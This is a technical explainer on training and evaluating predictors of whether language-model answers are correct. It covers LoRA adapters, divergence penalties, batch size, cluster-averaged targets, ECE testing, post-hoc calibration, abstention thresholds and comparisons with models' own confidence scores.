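A model with enough adjustable weights can go further and memorise individual examples. Because every label is either yes or no, the training loss is lowest when every output is 0 or 1. On new answers, outputs this extreme give a high loss when they are wrong. In the table above, scoring every answer at 0.99 when 80% are right gives an average cross-entropy of 0.93, which is worse than the 0.69 from scoring them all at 0.5.

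Training on each example only once reduces memorisation. The loss during the first pass is a fair estimate of how the model would do on a new answer, because the model computes it on each example before learning from that example. On later passes, the model has already seen the label. Xiao and colleagues make one pass over about 10,000 examples. Kapoor and colleagues make 10,000 updates with 32 examples each, or about 16 passes through a set of 20,000.

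Training for a single pass may stop too early, though. Xiao and colleagues also trained a predictor for Llama3.1-8B until its loss on a held-out validation set began to rise. It correctly classed 82.2% of answers as right or wrong, up from 79.2% after a single pass. Its AUROC rose from 0.857 to 0.894, while its ECE worsened from 0.017 to 0.023. The longer training is better for most uses, because the predictor became much better at ranking right answers above wrong ones and its probabilities remained close to the true frequencies.

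Validation loss is a better guide than validation accuracy to when to stop training. Accuracy depends only on whether each output is above or below 0.5. If the outputs for a group of answers move from 0.80 to 0.98 while 80% of the answers are right, accuracy stays the same but the cross-entropy loss rises.

### Which weights to train

Developers can train a few new weights on top of a language model or change how the model itself processes text. Kapoor and colleagues compared three designs:

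| Design | Weights that training changes | Where the probability comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | A small added network | The added network |
| LoRA | The added network and adapters inside the language model | The added network |
| LoRA + Prompt | Adapters inside the language model | The tokens for yes and no |

The probe takes the language model's last-layer features, which are the numbers the model computes just before choosing the next token. The language model's weights stay frozen. Mielke and colleagues' calibrator for BlenderBot worked in much the same way.

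LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap way to change the language model itself. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA keeps each chosen matrix W fixed and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, A and B:

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, B is 4,096 × r and A is r × 4,096. Here r is called the rank, and α controls how strongly the addition affects the model. Kapoor and colleagues set the rank to 8, so A and B together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with nearly 16.8 million in W. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before.

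Training only these adapters needs much less memory than training every weight. The predictor can still overfit, because adapters on dozens of matrices add up to millions of adjustable numbers and the training set has only about 20,000 labels.

#### Where frozen features are enough

On multiple-choice MMLU questions, the probe beat the methods that need no correctness training, including P(True) and the probability of the chosen letter. On open-ended questions, good performance required both the adapters and the worded prompt, and the probe did about as well as a classifier trained on general-purpose sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). So the frozen features seem to contain little information about correctness beyond what is in a general summary of the text.

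The formats plausibly differ because a multiple-choice answer is one letter, and the model's probabilities for the four letters already give some indication of whether it is right. In an open-ended answer, the probability is spread over many possible wordings. Kapoor and colleagues found that perplexity, a measure based on the average probability of an answer's tokens, was generally a poor guide to correctness on open-ended questions. Adapters can change the model's features to carry more information about correctness, which a network trained on frozen features can't do.

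The adapters' advantage also held when the answer format changed. A predictor with adapters and a worded prompt, trained only on multiple-choice answers, did better on open-ended answers than a probe trained on open-ended answers.

The worded prompt probably helps because even before fine-tuning, a language model can use its knowledge of the subject to answer a question about whether a statement is correct. An added network starts with random weights and has to learn from the labels alone which features matter.

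These findings come from models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. A larger model's frozen features might contain more information about correctness, so a probe is still worth trying first when only multiple-choice answers matter or when fine-tuning would take too much compute. Kapoor and colleagues' training runs each took one to three GPU-days.

### Penalising drift from the base model

Fine-tuning on yes-or-no labels can change a language model more than the task requires. To limit this, Kapoor and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss for their adapter designs:

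$$\text{total loss}=\text{cross-entropy}+\kappa\,\text{JSD}(P_0,P_\theta)$$

P₀ is the original model's probability distribution over the next token, and P_θ is the fine-tuned model's. Kapoor and colleagues compare the two at the tokens of the target sequence, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far each distribution is from the average of the two:

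$$\text{JSD}(P_0,P_\theta)=\tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(P_0\,\|\,M)+\tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(P_\theta\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac{1}{2}(P_0+P_\theta)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log ratio of two distributions' probabilities, weighted by the first distribution. The JSD is zero when the distributions are identical and is at most ln 2 (about 0.69).

Averaged over six models, the penalty had a large effect on calibration:

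| Training | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 29.9% | 70.2% |
| With the penalty | 10.8% | 71.6% |

The predictors without the penalty ordered the answers almost as well, but their probabilities were about 30 percentage points off on average. The penalty probably helps by keeping the adapters from making the large changes needed to push outputs towards 0 or 1.

Kapoor and colleagues label these results "KL", but they describe using the JSD in their method. They also tried the KL divergence in both directions, but neither worked as well. The KL divergence from the original model to the fine-tuned one encourages the fine-tuned model to spread its probability over all the continuations that were likely under the original. The KL divergence in the other direction lets the fine-tuned model concentrate on just one of them. They had no theoretical reason to prefer either behaviour,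 so they chose the penalty that gave the best predictor.

Xiao and colleagues' predictors were well calibrated without any such penalty, but their training was much gentler:

| Setting | Kapoor and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter rank r | 8 | 32 |
| Adapter scale α/r | 4 | 0.5 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| Examples per update | 32 | 16 |
| Number of updates | 10,000 | About 600 |

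The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights. Kapoor and colleagues' predictors had far more opportunity to drift because they were trained with ten times the learning rate and about sixteen times as many updates. However, their test was also harder because it used a benchmark missing from their training data, so the difference in ECE can't be attributed to the training settings alone. The penalty is most worth trying when training is long or the learning rate is high.

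### Batch size

The batch size is the number of examples the model averages over before it updates its weights. Xiao and colleagues tried eight batch sizes for a predictor of Qwen2.5-7B's correctness. The last column is an estimate based on one pass through 10,000 examples.

| Batch size | Accuracy | ECE | Approximate updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.750 | 0.102 | 80 |
| 64 | 0.780 | 0.039 | 160 |
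| 32 | 0.788 | 0.030 | 310 |
| 16 | 0.792 | 0.025 | 630 |
| 8 | 0.795 | 0.028 | 1,250 |
| 4 | 0.798 | 0.066 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 0.803 | 0.118 | 5,000 |
| 1 | 0.810 | 0.146 | 10,000 |

Accuracy, the share of answers that the predictor correctly classed as right or wrong, rose with every reduction in batch size. The ECE was lowest at a batch size of 16 and nearly six times as high at 1, where the predictor was the most accurate but the worst calibrated of the eight. A developer who chose the batch size by accuracy would therefore pick a predictor whose probabilities were off by almost 15 percentage points on average.

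At a batch size of 128, the model is updated only about 80 times, which is probably too few to correct the poor calibration it starts with. At a batch size of 1, every update depends on a single label and pushes the output towards either 0 or 1. The updates are noisy, and random variation in the logits makes some outputs more extreme than the evidence supports. Memorisation is a less likely cause, because the model sees each example only once.

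The differences between batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32 are too small to matter on a test set of about 3,500 answers. The best batch size also depends on other settings. For example, a lower learning rate might make small batches safe, since each noisy update would move the weights less. Sixteen is a reasonable starting point, but developers should compare several values using validation cross-entropy.

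A predictor that is less well calibrated after training may be the better choice if its probabilities will then be corrected. After one such correction, the expected calibration error was 0.010 with a batch size of 4 and 0.022 with a batch size of 16.

Earlier researchers had blamed cross-entropy for poor calibration and proposed replacing it. Xiao and colleagues kept it and got an ECE of 0.03 or less by choosing a suitable batch size, which suggests that replacing it isn't always necessary.

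### Training on cluster averages

Yes-or-no labels push outputs to extremes because a single label can't express an 80% chance. APRICOT, the method that Ulmer and colleagues introduced, replaces them with averages over similar questions. It works as follows:

1. The target model answers every training question, and a program marks each answer right or wrong.
2. A sentence-embedding model turns each question into a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings get similar lists.
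3. A clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN groups similar questions. It chooses the number of clusters itself, and Ulmer and colleagues set the minimum size to three questions.
4. For each cluster, the developer calculates the share of questions that the target model answered correctly. Every answer in the cluster gets this share as its training target.
5. A small text encoder, DeBERTaV3, reads each question and answer and learns to predict the target by minimising squared error.

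After training, the encoder can score new answers without any further clustering.

One cluster contains three questions about the number of fluid ounces in an imperial pint, half a pint and a quarter of a pint. If the target model got two right, all three answers, including the wrong one, would have a target of 0.67.

Ulmer and colleagues tested the method on Vicuna v1.5 (7 billion parameters) and GPT-3.5. They used trivia questions from TriviaQA and reading-comprehension questions from CoQA, with about 12,000 training examples from each. For comparison, they trained the same encoder on plain right-or-wrong labels.

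| Target model and dataset | Target model's accuracy | ECE, plain labels | ECE, cluster averages | AUROC, plain labels | AUROC, cluster averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, TriviaQA | 58% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Vicuna, CoQA | 44% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 85% | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| GPT-3.5, CoQA | 55% | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Cluster averages lowered the ECE in all four cases. They clearly improved the AUROC only for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, and did not change it on CoQA.

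#### How fair the comparison is

Apart from its targets, the version with plain labels also differed in using cross-entropy instead of squared error and in weighting the examples so that right and wrong answers counted equally overall. This weighting distorts probabilities in the same way as balancing the training set. GPT-3.5 got 85% of the TriviaQA questions right, so a predictor that fitted the weighted loss perfectly would output 0.50 for an answer with an 85% chance of being right. The weighting alone could explain the ECE of 0.14 in that case.

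Equal weighting alone can't explain the results on CoQA. The target models got about half of those questions right, so it could shift the probabilities by no more than about 0.06, but the plain-label predictors had ECEs of 0.16 and 0.13. Overfitting is a likely additional cause.

Xiao and colleagues' results show that plain labels can work well. Their single-model predictors for eight target models had an average ECE of 0.024 on TriviaQA, after training with unweighted cross-entropy and the natural proportions of right and wrong answers. These results aren't directly comparable with Ulmer and colleagues', because the predictors were much larger than Ulmer's encoder and the target models were different, but they are strong evidence that good calibration doesn't require cluster averages.

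#### What averaging gains and loses

Averaging makes the targets less noisy. If each answer in a cluster has an 80% chance of being right, a single label has a standard deviation of 0.40, while the average of three independent labels has a standard deviation of 0.23. Training on a target such as 0.67 also doesn't push the encoder's output to 0 or 1, even if the encoder memorises the example.

These benefits are limited when clusters are small. Most of Ulmer and colleagues' clusters contained three questions, so Vicuna's targets were mostly close to 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. GPT-3.5's targets on TriviaQA were often exactly 0 or 1, as expected at 85% accuracy, since three independent answers would all be right 61% of the time.

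The cost is that the target no longer represents the chance that one particular answer is right. In a cluster of n questions, the average target for an answer is

$$\frac{1}{n}\,p_{\text{own}}+\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)p_{\text{others}}$$

where p_own is that answer's chance of being right and p_others is the average chance for the rest of the cluster. Squared error is lowest when the encoder outputs this mixture. Suppose an answer has a 95% chance of being right, and the two other answers in its cluster have a 50% chance. The encoder would learn to output 0.65. Larger clusters reduce the noise further but give the answer itself even less influence, until the encoder learns only which questions are difficult.

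The encoder still learned from the answers. When Ulmer and colleagues gave it only the questions, its AUROC for Vicuna fell from 0.83 to 0.74 on TriviaQA and from 0.82 to 0.70 on CoQA. But for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, it fell only from 0.72 to 0.71, so the answers added almost nothing there.

The averages also depend on whether questions in a cluster are equally hard for the target model. The clustering ignores the passage, so some CoQA clusters group similarly worded questions about different passages. One contains several versions of "Did she have any children?", and the difficulty of each depends on its passage. Such a cluster gives the encoder a target close to the model's average accuracy on those questions, which helps calibration but gives little information about whether any one answer is correct.

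Cluster averages are therefore most useful when the predictor is small, the labels are noisy and there are enough questions to form coherent groups. Ulmer and colleagues recommend plain labels when there are too few questions or no good embedding model, and note that plain labels can do better in some settings.

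## Testing the probabilities, correcting them and acting on them

After training, developers need two more sets of labelled answers, one for fitting a correction to the predictor's probabilities and one for the final test. Xiao and colleagues set aside about 700 answers for the correction and about 3,500 for the test. The sets must not overlap, because a correction fitted to the test answers will also fit their chance features, and the test will then overstate how well the correction works.

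### Running the test

The predictor scores every test answer, and the developers sort the answers into bins by score. A reliability diagram plots each bin as a point, with the average score on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical axis. If the predictor is calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it underconfidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) gives only the average size of the errors, while the diagram also shows their direction and the scores at which they occur. For example, a predictor may be well calibrated for scores up to 0.8 but overconfident above that, which is the range that matters most if a system acts only on high scores.

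In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) drew such a diagram for the probabilities that 14 chat models gave to their own multiple-choice answers. Most of the models were clearly overconfident. They put the same number of answers in each bin, which helps when scores bunch together, because bins of equal width would leave some points based on only a few answers.

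Each point needs a confidence interval. Suppose a bin has an average score of 0.90, and 30 of its 40 answers are right. The 95% interval for the true share runs from about 0.60 to 0.86, which is good evidence that the predictor is overconfident there. If 6 of 8 answers were right, the share would be the same, but the interval would run from 0.41 to 0.93. Because that range includes 0.90, the bin would be only weak evidence of overconfidence.

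Developers can get confidence intervals for the ECE and the AUROC by bootstrapping. They draw as many questions as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, and recompute the measure. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. Whenever a question is drawn, all its answers should enter the sample together. When comparing two predictors, developers should use the same draws for both and compute the interval for the difference between their scores, because an unusually hard draw makes both look worse.

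Results for the whole test set can also hide errors that cancel. For example, a predictor might give 0.80 to every history and chemistry answer when 95% of the history answers and 65% of the chemistry answers are right. If the test set has equal numbers of each, the ECE is zero, although the probabilities are off by 15 percentage points in both subjects.

Kapoor and colleagues therefore plot the ECE and AUROC for each MMLU subject. But 3,500 answers spread over 57 subjects leave only about 61 per subject. At 80% accuracy, the 95% interval for a subject's accuracy is about 10 points either way, and roughly three of the 57 subjects would fall outside their intervals by chance even if the predictor were perfect. Combining the subjects into four broad categories, such as humanities and social sciences, narrows the interval to about 3 points either way.

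### How chance inflates the ECE

Random gaps between scores and outcomes don't cancel in the ECE, because it adds up their absolute sizes. Even a perfectly calibrated predictor will therefore have an ECE above zero on any real test set. In a bin of n answers with an average score of p, the expected gap from chance alone is about

$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The table applies this to a perfectly calibrated predictor whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

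| Test answers | Bins | Expected ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.03 |
| 3,500 | 10 | 0.02 |
| 3,500 | 100 | 0.05 |

An ECE of 0.10 on 100 answers is therefore not evidence of poor calibration. Chance probably also explains part of the average ECE of 0.026 for Xiao and colleagues' single-model predictors on MMLU. Using fewer bins reduces the effect of chance, but makes overconfident and underconfident predictions more likely to cancel out within a bin.

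Developers can use simulation to estimate the ECE their predictor would show if its scores were perfectly calibrated. They randomly label each test answer right or wrong, with the probability of "right" equal to the answer's score, and compute the ECE from those labels. They repeat this a few hundred times and take the average. Only an ECE above that average is evidence of miscalibration. Bootstrap intervals for the ECE also tend to be too high, because resampling adds noise that raises the ECE.

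### Four ways to correct the scores

Post-hoc calibration uses a simple function to convert each of the predictor's outputs p into a corrected probability q, without changing the predictor's weights. Developers fit the function using held-out labelled answers.

Temperature scaling divides the logits by a number T, the temperature, before the softmax. For a yes-or-no predictor, this amounts to dividing the log odds by T:

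$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A temperature (T) above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes scores away from it. With T at 2, the odds for a score of 0.90 fall from 9 to 3, so the score becomes 0.75. Kapoor and colleagues used their 2,000 held-out answers to find T. The method rarely overfits because it learns only one number. But it can't move a score of 0.5, and it moves scores above and below 0.5 in opposite directions, so it can't correct a predictor whose scores are all too low.

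Platt scaling can, because it adds an offset:

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=a\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+b$$

With a = 1 and b = ln 4, Platt scaling multiplies the odds by four, which is the correction worked out earlier for a balanced training set when 80% of real answers are right. But the new log odds are always a linear function of the old ones, so it can't fix a predictor that is accurate at low scores and overconfident only at high ones.

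Isotonic regression requires only that the corrected score never falls as the original score rises, without assuming a fixed formula. Of the ten invented answers from the first section, ordered from lowest score to highest, two are wrong, two are right, one is wrong and five are right. The algorithm starts with 0 for each wrong answer and 1 for each right one. Because the wrong answer at 0.70 comes after two right ones at 0.65, the values fall from 1 to 0, so the algorithm replaces all three with their average, 0.67. The corrected scores are 0 for the lowest two answers, 0.67 for the middle three and 1 for the top five. Isotonic regression can follow any rising pattern, but it also fits chance patterns in small samples. Here it would treat every future answer with a score of 0.85 or more as certain to be right, based on only five examples.

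Spline calibration fits a smooth curve made of pieces joined at points called knots. It can fit shapes that Platt scaling can't, and with few knots it is less prone than isotonic regression to fitting noise. Xiao and colleagues used two or four knots. They preferred splines partly because the curve can leave some high probabilities in place instead of compressing the whole range.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which an increasing function preserves. Temperature scaling therefore can't change it, and neither can Platt scaling as long as a is positive. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two scores, but it can make them equal, which may change the AUROC slightly. An ordinary spline can decrease in places, so it could reverse the order of some scores. After spline calibration, the AUROC of Xiao and colleagues' eight-model predictor stayed at 0.865 for Gemma3-27B's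 MMLU answers, while the ECE fell from 0.029 to 0.016.

Correcting each subject separately can help a predictor recognise more of the wrong answers, which none of these methods can do if developers apply one function to everything. In the history and chemistry example, separate corrections would replace 0.80 with 0.95 for history and 0.65 for chemistry, so the scores would now rank history answers above chemistry answers.

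### When correction helps and when it harms

Xiao and colleagues corrected three predictors of Qwen2.5-7B's correctness, which differed in the batch size used in training. Besides the four methods, they tried beta calibration, a relative of Platt scaling with one more adjustable number. They didn't include temperature scaling in this comparison. They also measured the root mean squared calibration error (RMSCE), which squares the gaps before averaging them, so large gaps count for more.

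| Correction | ECE, batch size 1 | RMSCE, batch size 1 | ECE, batch size 4 | RMSCE, batch size 4 | ECE, batch size 16 | RMSCE, batch size 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.146 | 0.177 | 0.066 | 0.117 | 0.027 | 0.085 |
| Spline | 0.052 | 0.119 | 0.010 | 0.074 | 0.022 | 0.078 |
| Isotonic | 0.034 | 0.140 | 0.039 | 0.148 | 0.032 | 0.122 |
| Beta | 0.043 | 0.113 | 0.022 | 0.078 | 0.022 | 0.084 |
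| Platt | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.055 | 0.113 | 0.044 | 0.097 |

Every method helped the badly calibrated predictor with a batch size of 1. Isotonic regression gave it the lowest ECE, but the spline and beta corrections gave it lower RMSCEs, which suggests that isotonic regression left some large errors. For the predictor with a batch size of 4, isotonic regression lowered the ECE but raised the RMSCE from 0.117 to 0.148, so a developer who looked only at the ECE would miss the increase.

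The predictor with a batch size of 16 needed little correction. The spline and beta methods improved it slightly, while isotonic regression and Platt scaling made both measures worse.

A second experiment gave similar results. Xiao and colleagues applied the corrections to predictions for eight target models on TriviaQA, where the predictor was already well calibrated. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE by 0.003 on average and spline calibration by 0.002, but neither change is clearly different from zero. Isotonic regression raised the ECE by 0.005, with a standard error of 0.004, which could be due to chance, but it also raised the RMSCE by 0.026, which is too large an increase to attribute to chance. Platt scaling raised the ECE by 0.013, nearly six times its standard error.

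The harm done by Platt scaling is surprising. In the form given above, setting a to 1 and b to 0 leaves the scores unchanged, so if the original scores are good, a fit to several hundred answers shouldn't move them far. The software may have caused the harm by using the probability p itself on the right-hand side instead of its log odds, in which case no choice of a and b leaves the scores unchanged. For perfectly calibrated scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best fit of that kind turns a score of 1 into 0.93 and a score of 0 into 0.07. This would match Xiao and colleagues' remark that Platt scaling compresses the distribution and rules out very confident predictions.

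Spline or beta calibration is the safer choice on this evidence, and temperature scaling is a good option when labelled answers are scarce. Developers should also compare the cross-entropy of the corrected and original scores on answers that weren't used to fit the correction, and keep the original scores if the correction doesn't lower it.

### From costs to a threshold

The payoff rule in the first section also works when gains and losses are measured in points. Suppose a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and abstaining scores 0. The expected score for answering is p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4, so the system should answer only when p is above 0.80. If a wrong answer loses c points instead, the threshold is c/(1 + c). Plaut and colleagues tested losses of 1 and 2, which give thresholds of 0.50 and 0.67.

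Suppose 1,000 answers fall into four equal groups, and a predictor doubles the true log odds of a correct answer in each group. It ranks the groups perfectly but is overconfident, and its predicted probabilities differ from the groups' actual accuracy by about 0.10 on average.

| Real chance of being right | Predictor's output | Payoff per answer shown | Calibrated system | Overconfident system |
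|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.997 | +0.75 | Answers | Answers |
| 0.85 | 0.97 | +0.25 | Answers | Answers |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | −0.25 | Abstains | Answers |
| 0.60 | 0.69 | −1.00 | Abstains | Abstains |

The calibrated system earns 250 points. The overconfident one also shows the 250 answers that have a 75% chance of being right, loses about 62 points on them, and finishes with 188. Temperature scaling with T = 2 would restore the correct probabilities and recover the lost points. Underconfidence can reduce the total just as much. If the predictor halved the log odds instead, the second group would get a score of 0.70, and the system would answer only the first group and again earn 188.

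A threshold can be chosen without calibrated probabilities. Plaut and colleagues imagine a model that scores all its right answers at 0.9 and all its wrong ones at 0.8. Those scores are badly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.85 separates the answers perfectly. They used 20 labelled questions to find the threshold for each model's scores, and abstaining below it improved the results substantially at both losses. But a threshold found this way suits only one set of losses. With calibrated probabilities, a hospital and a quiz app could use the same predictor and each work out its own threshold.

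### Answering at a fixed risk

Developers often set a limit on errors instead of assigning penalties to them. Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and should lower risk. A risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage.

Showing only the answers a model is most confident about doesn't always raise accuracy. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) reports results for several recent models' own confidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 92.7% of all questions and on 98.7% of the 30% it was most confident about. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 85.3% on all questions to 55.1% on the 30% it was most confident about.

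Xiao and colleagues tested trained predictors this way, with Llama3-70B as the target model. At a risk of 5%, their eight-model predictor gave 30.0% more coverage than Llama3-70B's own confidence and 10.8% more than a predictor trained on Llama3-70B's answers alone. They don't specify whether these are percentage points or relative increases. If coverage started at 30%, a gain of 30 points would raise it to 60%, while a relative gain of 30% would raise it only to 39%.

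The gains are probably in percentage points. If both were relative, the single-model predictor would cover only 17% more questions than Llama3-70B's own confidence (1.300/1.108 = 1.17). That is hard to reconcile with their AUROCs on MMLU, 0.803 for the predictor and 0.584 for the model's confidence. The curve depends only on the order of the scores, so the gain must come from better discrimination, and temperature scaling of Llama3-70B's confidence could not have produced it.

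Finding the 5% point on a risk–coverage curve requires the test labels, but a working system won't have them and must fix its threshold in advance. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026), which covers models for automated decisions, measured the effect of choosing the threshold on separate data. A model called Kev-9B could handle 12% of the cases in one dataset at 5% risk with a threshold chosen on the test data, but it handled only 2% with one chosen on separate data. Another model's coverage rose from 13% to 17% with the same change, but its actual risk was 5.8%, with an upper confidence bound of 8.4%.

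Developers need many labelled answers to show that the error rate is below a strict limit. Even if every labelled answer above a threshold is right, they need 59 of them to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If one is wrong, they need 93. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) builds this uncertainty into the choice of threshold. It calculates an upper bound on the error rate among answered questions and picks the threshold that lets the model answer the most questions while keeping the bound within the limit. The guarantee holds only if future questions resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

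Developers can check the result by plotting the target risk against the actual risk. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) does this for Ministral 8B on biomedical questions. Scores based on entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability, missed strict targets by a wide margin. With these scores, the model could reach a risk of 15% or less only by answering hardly any questions. Combining them with a trained correctness probe brought the actual risk much closer to the target. The combination also consistently improved the AUROC across four models and three datasets, though it helped less on the hardest dataset, where the models made so many mistakes that the probe was difficult to calibrate.

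### Whether people use the probabilities

In many systems, a person decides what to do with the probability. Kapoor and colleagues ran a preliminary study with 181 people, recruited online in the United States and split into groups of about 20. Each participant answered 60 multiple-choice MMLU questions, and most groups had help from Mistral 7B Instruct. The screen highlighted the model's answer and, depending on the group, showed a confidence percentage from the fine-tuned predictor, an untrained prompt or a random number generator.

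Participants who saw the fine-tuned predictor's percentages agreed with the model more often when the percentage was high than when it was low. Prompting without fine-tuning gave similar percentages for most answers, so these offered little guidance. Participants who saw random percentages mostly ignored them.

This is good evidence that people notice whether a confidence score is informative, but the evidence that informative scores improve their decisions is much weaker. Average accuracy was about the same across these groups, and the benefit went mainly to participants who scored lowest. The study may have been too small to detect a modest improvement. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two groups of 20 would have a standard error of about 3 points, so a real gain of 5 points could easily go undetected.

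Participants also learned after every question whether they had been right, so they could judge the model's reliability without looking at its confidence. People rarely get such feedback outside a study, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that confidence scores could matter more in ordinary use. The questions were hard for non-experts, and the largest difference in performance was between having the model's help and having none. In an earlier version with GPT-3.5, which was very accurate in most of the subjects, participants accepted nearly everything it proposed. The researchers also note that people often find numerical probabilities hard to interpret, so presenting them another way might work better.

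Some participants described their own thresholds. One grew sceptical below 50%, and another accepted nearly every answer above 45% and thought harder about the rest. A third followed the model whatever its confidence when they had no idea of the answer. That makes sense on a test where abstaining earns nothing, because someone guessing among four options has a 25% chance of being right and should therefore accept an answer with a 40% chance. Someone who is 90% sure of a different answer should reject the model's even at 80%.

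## Choosing between a separate predictor and the answering model's own confidence

A correctness predictor needs labelled answers, a training run and a second model to run beside the first. Several less demanding methods take a confidence score from the answering model without training it further. Newer methods train the answering model to state a calibrated probability with each answer.

### Four scores that need no training

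The score that needs the least extra computation is the probability that the model gave to its own answer, which it computes anyway. On a multiple-choice question, this is the probability of the chosen letter. Kapoor and colleagues found that it often separates right answers from wrong ones better as models improve. It works less well for open-ended answers, whose probability also depends on their wording and length. It is also harder to use with models that reason before answering. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out that such a model typically commits to an answer during its reasoning, so the answer's tokens have probabilities near 1 by the time it writes them out.

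P(True) avoids the problem of wording because the model only has to judge the answer with a "yes" or "no". It requires one more pass through the text.

Another option is to ask the model to write its confidence as a number, such as 90%. This works even with commercial systems that hide their token probabilities, but the numbers tend to bunch together. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per maths question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and even the wrong answers mostly had one of a few high values.

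The fourth score is agreement among repeated samples. Kapoor and colleagues drew ten answers to each question and used another model to group the ones that meant the same, which can take 45 comparisons per question. The scores were well calibrated but separated right answers from wrong ones poorly. A model that makes the same mistake every time looks certain, and this happens often in Meyer and colleagues' repeated TriviaQA samples.

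### Large models as judges of their own answers

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) provided the classic evidence for self-judgement in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Working at Anthropic, they tested models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. The largest models' probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, but replacing one option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration.

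For open-ended tasks, including trivia, arithmetic, maths word problems and code, the model first sampled an answer and then gave its P(True). Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right more often than answers overall, and larger models were better judges. Adding worked examples of the judging task to the prompt mainly improved calibration, with less effect on the AUROC. Showing the model several of its other answers to the same question before asking it to judge one could improve its judgement considerably. Kadavath and colleagues also note that models tend to find their own answers plausible, which is a weakness of this method.

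They found that models tuned on human feedback, which trains a model towards responses that people prefer, looked miscalibrated. Temperature scaling, described in the previous section, made these models fairly well calibrated on several evaluations by adjusting a single temperature. This suggests that the tuning had mostly made the probabilities too extreme, without destroying the information in them.

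Kapoor and colleagues got worse results from prompting than Kadavath and colleagues did. They prompted LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3 and Mistral models with open-ended MMLU questions, without worked examples. Calibration didn't improve as the models became more capable. AUROC improved slightly, but the best prompted model still scored far below the weakest fine-tuned predictor. These results are compatible with those of Kadavath and colleagues, whose models were also less well calibrated without examples. Together, the results suggest that self-judgement depends heavily on the model and the prompt.

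### How much a trained predictor adds

Xiao and colleagues compared several methods of judging Llama3.1-8B's answers to MMLU questions:

| Method | Model that judged the answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | Probably Qwen3-8B | 0.219 | 0.807 |
| Stated confidence | Qwen3-8B | 0.160 | 0.805 |
| Stated confidence | Qwen3-32B | 0.161 | 0.833 |
| Stated confidence with five labelled examples | Qwen3-32B | 0.103 | 0.862 |
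| Trained predictor | Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on Llama3.1-8B's answers | 0.017 | 0.857 |

Llama3.1-8B probably didn't judge its own answers in any of these rows. Xiao and colleagues' discussion implies that Qwen3-8B gave the stated confidence in the second row. They don't clearly say which model judged the answers for P(True). A note on one figure refers to Llama3.1-8B's own confidence, but in two other tests without training, Llama3.1-8B judged itself with AUROCs of only 0.668 and 0.717. Qwen3-8B judged Llama's answers with an AUROC of 0.819, much closer to the 0.807 in the table.

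If Qwen3-8B was the judge, the first and last rows are results for the same model before and after fine-tuning. The gain over Llama3.1-8B's own P(True) would then be larger than it appears in the table, from about 0.72 to 0.86.

The difference in ECE exaggerates the value of training, because the predictor learned from about 10,000 labelled answers while the P(True) scores were uncorrected. Fitting a simple calibration curve to a few hundred labelled answers would remove much of the 0.219, but it wouldn't raise the AUROC. The lasting gain from training is therefore the rise in AUROC from 0.807 to 0.857. This means that the share of pairs in which a wrong answer is ranked above a right one falls from 19.3% to 14.3%, or by about a quarter.

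The fourth row shows the strongest competitor to the trained predictor. For each answer, Xiao and colleagues searched the labelled training set for the five most similar examples and put them in the prompt. With these examples, Qwen3-32B ranked the answers as accurately as the trained 8-billion-parameter predictor, but it took 2.6 seconds per answer, about 20 times as long as the predictor's 0.125 seconds. The examples didn't help Qwen3-8B, whose AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.785.

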